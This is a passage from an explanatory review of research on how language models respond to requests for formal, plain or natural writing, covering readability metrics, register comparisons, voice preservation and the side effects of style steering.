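At the later of the two processing stages studied, ten features ranked among the 100 with the highest Δ in all three languages. In 10,000 random shuffles of the slang and literal labels, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7, so ten is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But 210 other features ranked in the top 100 for only one language, so most of what the model had learned about slang was specific to one language, and only a small part was shared by all three.

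Kialy and colleagues tested whether the core affects what the model writes by combining the ten features into a single direction and adding it to the model's internal activity while it completed sentences such as "In my opinion, the movie was…". Pushing the activity in the informal direction produced casual completions with local slang, such as the Russian "krutym" ("awesome"). This also worked in six languages that had not been used to find the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. On a scale from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal), the average score in these six languages fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal.

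Most of that change came from pushing towards informality. Pushing the other way removed slang but did not make the text very formal, as expected, since the researchers had found the features by looking for slang. The experiment does not show that the shared core could help a model choose between hapsyo and haeyo, neither of which is slang.

Kialy and colleagues suggest that the shared representation may also work partly as a hub anchored in English, rather than being equally tied to all languages. When they checked which words the shared features promote, they found English ones such as "dudes" and "vibes". About 10% of the steered completions switched language, usually to English.

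The formality scores have a similar problem, because they came from another language model, GPT-4o mini. Its scores correlated moderately (0.62) with human ratings in English, Hebrew, Russian and German, and nobody checked them in the other five languages. Kialy and colleagues warn that such a judge may apply Western ideas of formality to languages such as Thai and Amharic. The Korean results add to this concern, because model judges often missed distinctions that a program could find in the last syllables of a sentence. A similar program could identify honorific forms in Hindi, but it couldn't determine which people they should be used for.

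## What does a model do when asked to be plain, and plain for which reader?

A person who asks for "plain" writing may want short words and sentences, a text that its intended readers can understand and use, or a style without metaphors or flourishes. Good instructions for a kettle have all three qualities, but many texts have only one or two.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, print two examples. A summary for children describes an attempt to harvest wind energy with artificial cottonwood leaves. Most adults could follow it easily, although its first two sentences are 28 and 32 words long. The other text is the abstract of a medical paper about measuring "GCDC" in patients with jaundice. It has no ornament and some of its sentences are short, but a reader from outside the field will learn very little from it. (It spells out the abbreviation as "glycochenodeoxycholic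 acid", which doesn't help much.)

### Official definitions

The US *Plain Writing Act of 2010* defines plain writing as "clear, concise, well-organized" writing that follows the best practices for its subject and intended audience. Its stated purpose is communication that "the public can understand and use", so the definition is mainly about readers, although "concise" describes the text itself. The Act requires federal agencies to write plainly in documents such as tax forms and letters about benefits, but nobody can sue an agency for failing to do so.

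Agencies have to turn this into advice for their staff, and some of that advice is mostly about wording. The Indian Health Service's *The Plain Writing Act* lists ten tips, such as using simple words, active verbs and short sentences. None of the tips is about checking whether a reader can use the document.

*Plain language*, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a document as plain if its wording, structure and design are clear enough for its intended readers to easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The standard recommends familiar words and concise sentences, but it also recommends testing the document with readers. ISO explicitly prefers evidence of successful use to "mechanical measures such as readability formulas". It also distinguishes plain language, which is for a general audience, from "easy language", which is for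 people who have trouble reading, for instance because they are not fluent. Someone who asks a model to "make this plain" could mean either.

Under ISO's definition, whether a text is plain depends on its reader, so a hospital letter can be plain to a nurse but baffling to the patient. A request that asks only for "plain" writing is therefore underspecified, because it doesn't say who the reader is.

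### What models produce

Models seem to differ in what they take "plain" to mean. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) compares models that rewrote medical texts in plain language. Without extra training, the readability scores of their outputs varied widely, probably because the models interpreted the prompts differently. Most of them oversimplified, which likely removed detail and made the texts less coherent. After further training on plain-language texts written by experts, the models' scores became more alike.

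Oversimplified text can look plain without being easy to understand. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 medical abstracts that already had plain summaries written by people. A language model wrote six more summaries of each, with prompts that stressed simplicity, coherence or other qualities. Then 150 American adults without medical training rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about them, which were the same whichever version they had read.

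All six kinds of model summary had lower Flesch-Kincaid grades than the human summaries, so they were easier by that formula. Readers rated the two about equally but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The prompt that asked for simplicity produced the summaries with the lowest ratings for simplicity, though not significantly lower than the human ones.

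These results come from 1,346 responses, only 459 of which passed a stricter check on attention and completion time. Careless answers are more likely to hide a difference in understanding than to create one, so the human advantage is probably real for this model and these texts.

Other comparisons of models with human writers have opposite results, largely because the researchers asked the models for different things. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models summarize biomedical papers in about a sentence each, then compared the results with 35,621 summaries that researchers had written for annotated reference lists. The researchers' summaries averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 15.3, slightly easier than the original abstracts at 16.2. The models' summaries were harder than both, ranging from 18.1 for Llama 4 to 23.8 for gpt-oss.

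Much of the gap comes from sentence length. Sentences by gpt-oss averaged 38 words, while the researchers' averaged 22. Under the formula, those 16 extra words add about six grade levels. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models also use too much technical jargon.

However, the prompt never asked for plain language. It told the model to act as "an expert scientific assistant" and write "bibliography annotations", and it included five examples to follow. The result is therefore some evidence of the models' default style when they write for specialists, in which they packed more into each sentence than specialists did. The experiment doesn't show how they would have written if asked to be plain.

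Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, gave ChatGPT detailed instructions for writing plainly. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence, each with a plain-language summary. The researchers based their prompt on Cochrane's own guidance and revised it when early versions led ChatGPT to invent or omit content. They then generated new summaries for 18 reviews and mixed them with the published ones. Thirteen assessors, who didn't know which were which, gave ChatGPT's summaries a median of 10 out of 10 for readability and the human ones 8. They considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to publish with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones. ChatGPT's summaries also scored slightly better on two readability formulas.

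Two of the assessors were co-authors, who supplied half of the ratings, and nobody tested whether readers understood the summaries. The result is therefore compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that readers also thought well of model summaries but learned less from them. The trial also provides little evidence about how models respond to a bare request for "plain", since the researchers had explained what Cochrane means by it.

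### Why readability scores are weak evidence

Researchers who study plain-language summaries rely heavily on readability formulas. Cachola and colleagues found 18 relevant papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade was their most common readability measure. Only four papers used a language model as a judge.

To test such measures, they used 60 summaries of ten scientific papers, some written by experts and some by GPT-3. Readers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for ease of reading. They compared the average ratings with the scores from eight formulas and the judgments of five language models. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with readers and 0 means none.

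| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall score | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Language models (range of five) | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Flesch-Kincaid formula rates the children's summary about wind energy as harder than the GCDC medical abstract, giving them grade levels of 16.5 and 10.0. "Electricity" counts as difficult because it has many syllables, while "GCDC" counts as easy. A Llama model that rated the same texts for ease gave the summary 4 out of 5 and the abstract 1. The formula makes the same mistake with whole collections. It ranked computer science abstracts, which are written for experts, as the second most readable of ten sets of texts, while Llama ranked them last.

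Cachola and colleagues give two reasons. The formulas mostly come from education, where "readable" means suitable for a certain school grade, whereas a plain summary should give an adult non-expert the gist. The formulas also miss things that help these readers. One summary in the collection describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome and explains that this is "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but six of the eight formulas put it at college level or above because they penalize the long term and don't account for the explanation.

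With only sixty summaries, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the order of the formulas could easily change with other texts. Cachola and colleagues recommend dropping the Flesch-Kincaid grade for plain summaries and using the Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau scores alongside language models.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* that recent GPT models add many qualifications when they revise research papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. AI reviewers rated such rewrites clearer, but people in a small study found them harder to read. A developer who used AI judges to make a model plainer could therefore make its writing worse for people.

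People can find a text easy and still misunderstand it, so even a score that matched readers' ratings perfectly would not show whether they understood the text. Guo and colleagues compared ten other automatic measures with readers' answers to questions. Only one, which checks whether questions about the content can be answered from the summary, was significantly related to understanding. Lyu and Ke's scores are therefore good evidence that the models wrote longer sentences, but weaker evidence that the models' summaries are harder to understand.

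### One version for readers who know different amounts

The audience for a plain text can be very broad. The science writing part of ISO's *Plain language* standard (2026) covers readers from young students to decision-makers in industry and government.

Simpler versions help some of these readers much more than others. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who knew least about a topic scored the simplest version far above the most complex one for ease, understanding and interest. The gap in understanding scores was 1.10 for these readers and 0.63 for those slightly more familiar with the topic. For the three most familiar groups, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read GPT-4's simplified summaries of court opinions were more likely to identify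 the decision correctly than people who read summaries by human experts. Readers who had not attended college found the GPT-4 summaries especially useful.

This seems to support writing a single simple version, since it helped beginners and did no detectable harm to the rest. But simplifying can remove precise terms that experienced readers need, a loss that such ratings don't capture. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific or technical training judged summaries from other disciplines and preferred a model's simplification for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. However, the model had replaced terms such as "NP-hard", which names a precise class of difficult computing problems, with generic phrases. The change may help a biologist, but a computer scientist can no longer tell which kind of difficulty the paper is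 about.

### Summaries for one reader at a time

A model could avoid this compromise by writing a separate version for each person. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 50 American adults who had no medical training. Each person read six summaries, each of a different Cochrane review. The first three were the published summaries, written by experts. For the other three, participants first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions. The system then wrote a new summary from the review's abstract and the conversation.

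The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the tailored ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with tailored summaries and 13 did worse, mostly by a single point. In some of the larger declines, the conversation had introduced speculation or moved away from the main findings. Education, health literacy and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would do better.

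Participants also rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, especially for explaining unfamiliar concepts. But the ratings had practically no relation to comprehension, which is a problem for developers who try to improve "plain" writing by asking users whether they liked it.

The gain may not come from tailoring alone. Participants had already discussed the research with a chatbot before they read a tailored summary. They always read the expert summaries first, so practice may also have helped, and the two kinds of summary differed in length and style. An experiment could separate these effects by having some people hold the same conversation and then read a standard summary.

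Chan and colleagues tested separately for drawbacks by having five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. With a structured profile, GPT-5.2 met 55% of the reader's requests for background and explanation, up from 33%. But the share of its explanatory claims that an automatic check could verify fell from 64% to 51%, and agreement with the source abstract fell from 98% to 95%. The check used only five extracts from the medical literature, so an unverified claim isn't necessarily false. Still, these declines make sense, because a model that explains more has to add statements that aren't in the abstract.

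Some models also reinforced biased ideas about protected groups, mostly when the profile was a first-person life story. A small Qwen3 model did this most often, in 6.5% of its summaries. Neither GPT model did.

### Letting the reader change the level

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) built a chatbot that let readers choose the level of each answer. A slider switched the answer between five levels, written for audiences from a college student to a senior researcher. Sixteen people, mostly from scientific and technical backgrounds, used it to explore subjects they knew little about. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten said the levels should differ more. With an ordinary chatbot, seven ended up typing the level they wanted.

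Models then answered 98 scientific questions at all five levels. Each step up was supposed to increase the length, the number of separate facts and the jargon, measured as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. Length usually did increase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best on jargon, increasing it at every step for 46% of the questions, while GPT-5.1 did so for just 5%. The Claude model increased all three measures at every step for only 17%.

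This test is strict, because one slip in four steps counts as failure, and five versions in random order would pass less than 1% of the time. Most of the slips were at the expert end. GPT-5.1 increased jargon for 95% of questions between the college student and the junior PhD student, but for only 28% between the postdoctoral researcher and the senior researcher. Those last two readers may not need different vocabulary. Claude's score rose from 46% to 80% when the levels ran from a child to an expert instead. Newer models may do better, but a slider will be most useful where its levels correspond to real differences between readers.

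A single plain version can serve a mixed audience fairly well if the readers need the same facts and differ mainly in vocabulary. The model can keep a technical term and explain it, as the summary of the breath test did. A doctor can read the explanation in a second or two, but would lose information if "lung disease" replaced the name of the syndrome. One version works less well when readers need different facts. Someone newly diagnosed with diabetes may want to know what the disease does, while someone who has had it for years may want to compare treatments. If a summary covers both at length, each reader has to search for the relevant part. ISO's rule is to put the primary audience first when needs conflict, but a model can follow it only if it can identify that audience.

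## What does a model do when asked to sound natural, and natural by whose standard?

When GPT-3.5 rewrote the chair passage to read "more naturally in English", it used contractions and everyday phrases. But someone who asks for natural writing may want it to sound idiomatic to native speakers, like conversation, like a person rather than a machine, or like the particular person who will sign it.

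Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler learned English as an adult and has drafted this sentence: "I am writing for informing you that the boiler is broken since Monday, causing significant inconvenience." Each meaning calls for a different edit:

| What "natural" means | A possible edit |
|---|---|
| idiomatic to native speakers | "I am writing to inform you that the boiler has been broken since Monday, causing significant inconvenience." |
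| conversational | "Hi, the boiler's been broken since Monday and it's a real pain." |
| like a person and not a machine | "I am writing to inform you that the boiler has been broken since Monday. We are washing in cold water." |
| like this tenant | "The boiler is broken since Monday. We wait for your call." |

The idiomatic edit corrects the grammar but leaves the letter as stiff as before. The conversational edit might suit a landlord who is also a friend. The edit meant to sound less like a machine replaces a stock phrase with a fact that the tenant would have to supply. The last edit keeps "is broken since", which a native speaker would correct.

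Researchers have hardly tested which of these meanings a model's output reflects. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found nine papers that used more than one type of prompt, but none focused on how the resulting language differed. Researchers know much more about how much model prose differs from human prose.

### Human and model prose, register by register

Much of this research relies on a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. He counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and contractions, in texts from 23 registers, then used factor analysis to find groups of features that tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts, so they belong to a dimension that Biber interpreted as narrative. Another dimension runs from "involved" writing, with many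 second-person pronouns and verbs such as "believe", to "informational" writing. A text's score on each of the six dimensions is a weighted sum of its feature counts.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) used Biber's features to show that post-trained models tend towards a dense, noun-heavy style that doesn't fit the conventions of many genres. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), these models used present participle clauses, like "causing significant inconvenience" in the tenant's draft, two to five times as often as people did.

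Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested 16 models on a wide range of British English and Czech writing. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text, told it to continue "in the same manner and style", and compared the result with what the human author had written next. People's style also changes in the course of a text, so the researchers used that change as a yardstick. For each dimension:

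shift = average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts

A model's overall score is the square root of the sum of its squared shifts, so a lower score means a closer match.

In English, most models moved towards informational writing and towards explicit reference, identifying people, places and times in the text instead of relying on the situation to make them clear. The second change resembles what Heylighen and Dewaele call deep formality. The models had much less trouble matching how narrative a text was. A version of Llama 3.1 without post-training produced the best match, about as close to the human continuations as the two parts of the human texts were to each other.

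GPT-3.5 fell to the bottom of the English ranking when it was given the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023. Someone using a chat window may therefore get less human-like prose than a researcher who sends the same model a bare request.

The models did much worse in Czech. The best score was close to 40, about as bad as the worst scores in English, and some models missed the human style on all eight dimensions used for Czech. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the dimensions differ and standard errors depend on the number of texts. But several models couldn't produce usable Czech at all, which supports the general conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) found that the sentence structures Llama 3.1 used in Chinese were closer to human English than to native Chinese. A Czech or Chinese user who asks for natural writing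 could therefore get grammatical sentences that follow English habits.

These tests were generous in one respect, because the models had 500 words of human prose to imitate. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, only described the situation. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages and jobs, where they were and what they talked about. Seven open models each wrote 600 texts in each of five registers, and the researchers compared them with human texts from before ChatGPT. Their measure of distance uses the similarity of every pair of texts on Biber's 67 features:

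distance = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The distance is zero if the two collections have the same mix of features. Two samples of human writing from the same register were rarely more than 0.0025 apart. Every model's writing was further than this from human writing in every register, and the gap was much larger for conversation than for how-to articles.

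The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell human texts from model texts by their feature counts. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Register | Closest models | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Qwen | 98.8% |
| BBC news | Qwen | 95.4% |
| Introductions to research papers | Apertus | 95.1% |
| Stories from a Reddit forum | Qwen | 92.3% |
| How-to articles | Apertus | 92.0% |

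All the models used longer words than people did in every register. Nearly all used more present participle clauses and nominalizations, as Reinhart and colleagues had found. In conversation, they put prepositions at the front of clauses more often, as in "the man to whom I spoke", where most people would say "the man I spoke to". Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, although it made a small Llama model much better at stories and news.

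The models' texts also varied less than people's in every register except conversation. Dentella, Huang and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-3.5 (*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, 2025). With one set of prompts, its student essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable on the main measure of how it used words such as "the" and "that", and both resembled human encyclopedia entries more than human essays. Another set of prompts produced a larger difference, but it was still smaller than the difference between human essays and human entries.

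### Conversational, but not like a transcript

Nieth and colleagues used transcripts of real conversations as their standard. Real speech is full of repetition and unfinished sentences, so a user who asks for a conversational email would not want it to match the transcripts. The user wants writing that borrows a few features of speech, and a model's tidy dialogue may be close to that even though it is far from the transcripts.

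People also adjust how they talk to suit the other person. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do this by letting 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in about 2,700 dialogues. One of their measures compares the length of a reply, a, with the length of the turn before it, b:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

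If the other person writes 10 words and the model writes 30, the similarity is 0.5. If both write 10, it is 1.

In 62.5% of the comparisons, the models matched the length of the other speaker's turn significantly more closely than the original human reply had. In 79.2%, they reused significantly more of the other speaker's words. Assistant models generally did this less than models without post-training, which often made their replies more like the human ones. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and exercises by English learners, so the figures might differ for ordinary chat. Still, the results suggest that a model can sound unnatural by matching the other speaker too closely.

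### Keeping the writer's own voice

Someone who asks a model to make a personal story more natural probably wants it to keep sounding like them. Van Nuenen's experiment with 300 personal stories shows how much of the writer's style a routine revision removes. He measured 13 markers of style, such as word length, commas and vocabulary variety. When he asked three models from different companies for an improved version, each marker moved in the same direction in all three. Commas became 67% more frequent, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

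He also tested whether a program could use such traits to match each rewritten story to its original. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The first three rows of the table give the average change in the 13 markers, relative to how much each one normally varies. A change of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to "improve" | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
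| Asked only to "rewrite" | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| Asked to keep the author's voice | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| "Improved" stories matched to their originals | 14.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The choice of model therefore mattered more than the instruction to keep the author's voice. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than the other two models did with it. However, the stories averaged only 244 words, which is short for this kind of matching, and nobody tested which changes readers notice.

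The models cut more contractions from transcribed speech than from formal written recollections, which van Nuenen explains as a pull towards one polished register. He also reports that contractions rose slightly in the recollections, which would mean that the models move the two kinds of text towards this register from opposite directions. The evidence for the rise is weaker, because it appears in GPT-5.4's results, while contractions fell slightly on average across the three models.

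His explanation fits better if the models respond to a text as a whole. The transcripts started with fewer contractions than the Reddit posts but lost more of them, so the initial number of contractions can't be the only cause. Other signs of speech may have prompted heavier rewriting. One speaker, a chief actuary, talked about what healthcare costs are "gonna be" and said that people in his profession "develop some unique skills". Gemini rewrote the second remark to say that the profession "equips you with a highly specialized and unique skill set".

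Asking models to keep the author's voice worked well for some traits. Ordinary rewrites had fewer clauses about what people did or saw, but the request almost eliminated this loss. It also roughly halved the increase in word length. But the models still added phrases such as "looking back", which make the narrator sound more distant from the events.

With Claude, the request to preserve the voice even made the stories more alike. The spread between stories narrowed on 95% of the 58 traits in this part of the analysis, compared with 78% for the ordinary request. In one original story, the writer notices that a stranger online has changed their name to "disgusting trash" and messages them to ask if they are okay. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." It seems to have taken "voice" to mean a literary voice, which this writer didn't have.

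Examples of a person's writing might help a model more than the word "voice" does. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers, along with a summary of what the new text should cover. The models came fairly close to the writers' styles in news articles and emails but did poorly with blogs and forum posts, and extra samples helped only a little. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may imitate better. The difference between genres makes sense, though, because a work email leaves less room for personal habits than a blog does.

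### What happens to traces of a first language

For a writer like the tenant, idiomatic English and a personal voice can conflict, because some of their writing habits come from their first language. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) measured how much of the first language's (L1's) influence survives when a model rewrites research abstracts. They trained classifiers to recognize which of eight groups an abstract's authors belonged to: American or British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The clues in such polished writing are subtle, such as how often authors use articles like "the".

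One classifier scored 0.73 on abstracts from 2015 or earlier, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.13. The score fell to 0.46 when GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, and to 0.37 when a small Gemma model rewrote them instead. Both lower scores are averages across three instructions that ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency.

Utami and Sasano call the result an upper bound on the effect in practice, because they had one model rewrite every abstract in full, whereas some researchers don't use these tools and others use them only for particular sentences. Published abstracts changed much less. The classifier scored 0.64 on those from 2016 to 2022 and 0.62 on those from 2023 to 2025, and only the drop after 2015 was statistically significant. Machine translation improved at that time, several years before ChatGPT, so the trend didn't begin with assistants.

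The measurements have other weaknesses. The researchers inferred the authors' first languages from their names and workplaces, a method that can be wrong for someone who grew up abroad. The classifiers were also trained only on the original abstracts, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar style of the rewrites. A classifier trained on rewritten text might still find traces of the first language.

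The classifier's errors hint at whose English the rewrites resemble. Among the oldest abstracts, it recognized 56% of the British ones before GPT-4o rewrote them and only 11% afterward. It also labelled far more texts American, which fits the common observation that these tools favour American conventions. But American English can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also overused the Korean label. The published figures imply that it labelled about 114 of the 400 rewritten texts American and about 86 Korean, although each group had written only 50.

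A separate analysis of the published abstracts supports the same conclusion. French, German and Italian authors used to write "the" and "a" more often than East Asian authors, but in abstracts from 2023 onwards their use of articles had dropped towards the East Asian level. Utami and Sasano interpret this as movement towards a neutral register that models tend to produce, rather than towards native speakers' English. If they are right, a writer who asks a model for "natural" English in order to sound like a native speaker may instead sound like other people who use models.

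### A Kenyan writer asked for a "human touch"

Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, describes in an essay how he spent days on a proposal and was then asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. He accepts that he, like ChatGPT, writes balanced sentences, connects them with linking phrases and uses dashes, but he objects to the assumption about where that style came from.

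Olang learned this style at school. Kenyan pupils of his generation took an exam at the end of primary school that included a 40-minute composition, and the mark could decide which secondary school they went to. They learned to open with a proverb, to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", and to end with a moral that returned to the proverb. Teachers read the best essays aloud as examples, which Olang compares to training data. He traces the style to the English of British colonial officials and missionaries, which remained a sign of education and class after independence. He thinks ChatGPT sounds like a pupil with top marks in composition because it learned from a mass of formal text.

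The essay is good evidence that a person can learn this style without a machine and then have to defend it. It can't establish that ChatGPT writes this way for the reason he gives. Comparing Kenyan exam essays with model prose would show how similar they are, but neither of the large comparisons of registers included such essays. Milička and colleagues took their English texts from a collection of British writing. Nieth and colleagues used British conversations, BBC news, research papers and two popular websites. "Human-like" in their results means similar to those collections, and an essay that earned top marks in Nairobi might also differ greatly from them.

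Readers of the same text can disagree about whether it sounds human. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a dispute over the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The prize praised "the confidence and restraint of its voice", but within a week of the announcement a reader posted online that the story looked entirely AI-generated. Its authorship remains disputed. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* raises the same concern about students accused of cheating and employees whose colleagues dismiss their emails as "obviously ChatGPT".

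Judging by van Nuenen's results, a model asked to "improve" Olang's proposal might well have added more dashes. If asked to make it sound more natural, the model might have added contractions and everyday phrases, as GPT-3.5 did with the chair passage. Those changes could have satisfied the person who wanted a human touch, but they would have removed what a Kenyan teacher would have rewarded.

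## Does asking for one trait change others?

The tenant with the broken boiler could ask for a more formal letter and get one that is also longer and harder to read. Unrequested changes like these are side effects. Researchers will miss them if they check only whether the letter became more formal, so they have to measure other traits too.

### A text as a point

Chang and colleagues designed a test that does this. They score each text on four scales: reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid grade), formality (the Heylighen-Dewaele score), word variety and length. Word variety is the average number of words that go by before repetition pushes the share of different words below a threshold. Each scale runs from 0 to 1, a range that covers the middle 95% of the real texts they collected. On the length scale, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509.

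A request to rewrite a text then becomes a request to move it from one point to another. Three measures describe how well a model does:

Steering error = distance from the wanted point to the obtained point

Miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance the user requested

Orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction ÷ distance the text actually moved

All three are 0 for a perfect rewrite. Miscalibration shows whether the model went too far or not far enough in the requested direction. Orthogonality, which can't exceed 1, shows how much of the change was in traits the user didn't ask to change.

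Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. With only those two coordinates, the result might look like this:

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.4 (grade 6.8) | 0.4 (score 52) |
| What the user wanted | 0.7 (grade 9.9) | 0.4 (score 52) |
| What the model wrote | 0.6 (grade 8.9) | 0.6 (score 58) |

The rewrite is 0.1 short of the goal on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so:

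Steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

Miscalibration = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.33

Orthogonality = 0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71

The model made two-thirds of the requested change in difficulty and raised formality by just as much, although the user wanted no change in formality.

### What the models changed

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals for each, or 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four traits and kept the fourth the same. In the prompts, Chang and colleagues used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. They spread the goals evenly, so a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one such as "more formal and longer".

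Llama 3.3 had the best median orthogonality, at 0.718, so the worked example is close to a typical result for the best model. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for a small Llama 3.1 model and 0.455 for a large one. But neither larger nor newer models had much less sideways movement. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may do better.

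The figure of 0.718 somewhat overstates the side effects, because orthogonality also rises when a model changes the requested traits in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for a text that is 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder but leaves its formality unchanged, orthogonality is again 0.71, although no other trait has changed. Llama 3.3 had a steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random levels of each trait, but this comparison doesn't show how well a human editor would do.

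Requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality give clearer evidence of side effects. When Llama 3.3 was asked to make easy, informal texts harder to read, it also tended to make them more formal. The formulas for difficulty and formality count different features of a text, so a higher score on one doesn't require a higher score on the other.

Llama 3.3 was also less accurate on requests that went against this pattern. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba showed a similar gap.

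### Better prompts, more attempts and more training

Chang and colleagues tested three remedies on a small Llama 3.1 model. More detailed prompts mainly brought the amount of change closer to what was requested. Median miscalibration fell to 0.444 when the prompt suggested specific edits and dropped the instruction to leave everything else alone. Orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, stayed high with every kind of prompt.

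The researchers then had the model write several versions of each text and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, the small model's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. So the model can produce suitable rewrites, but rarely on the first try. Each further doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031. This method also needs a target to compare the versions with, which someone who types "more formal" doesn't supply.

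The last remedy the researchers tried was reinforcement learning, in which rewrites scored higher the closer they came to the goal. To keep the problem simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality and trained the model on requests to change one of them. The table's averages for new texts aren't comparable with the medians from the harder test.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
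|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved the requested change but did not reduce side effects, as measured by orthogonality (lower is better). The untrained model had copied the source text in 13% of cases, which lowered its score because a copy has no side effects. The trained model stopped copying and made real changes while keeping orthogonality about the same, so the result is better than it looks. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025, but average miscalibration rose to 1.463.

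Chang and colleagues also report that training made the model better at controlling the two traits independently. The gap in average orthogonality (lower is better) between requests that went against the usual pattern and requests that followed it shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But it shrank mainly because scores for requests that followed the pattern worsened, from 0.216 to 0.322. Scores for requests that went against it barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

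Training changed how the model handled one request to make a post more formal but easier to read. Before training, it turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". After training, it still used longer words than the original but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which lowered the reading grade.

Asked only to make a news story less formal, the trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted". It also added so many filler words that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. Readers probably wouldn't find the slangy version harder, but by the measure that guided the training, the increased difficulty was a side effect.

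### Twelve words that developers use

Developers often describe the style they want from a chatbot in a word or two, such as "friendly" or "concise". In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found 342 chatbots in 127 research papers, and about half of the chatbots had only one such word in their instructions. The researchers selected 12 common style words and tested what else each one changed.

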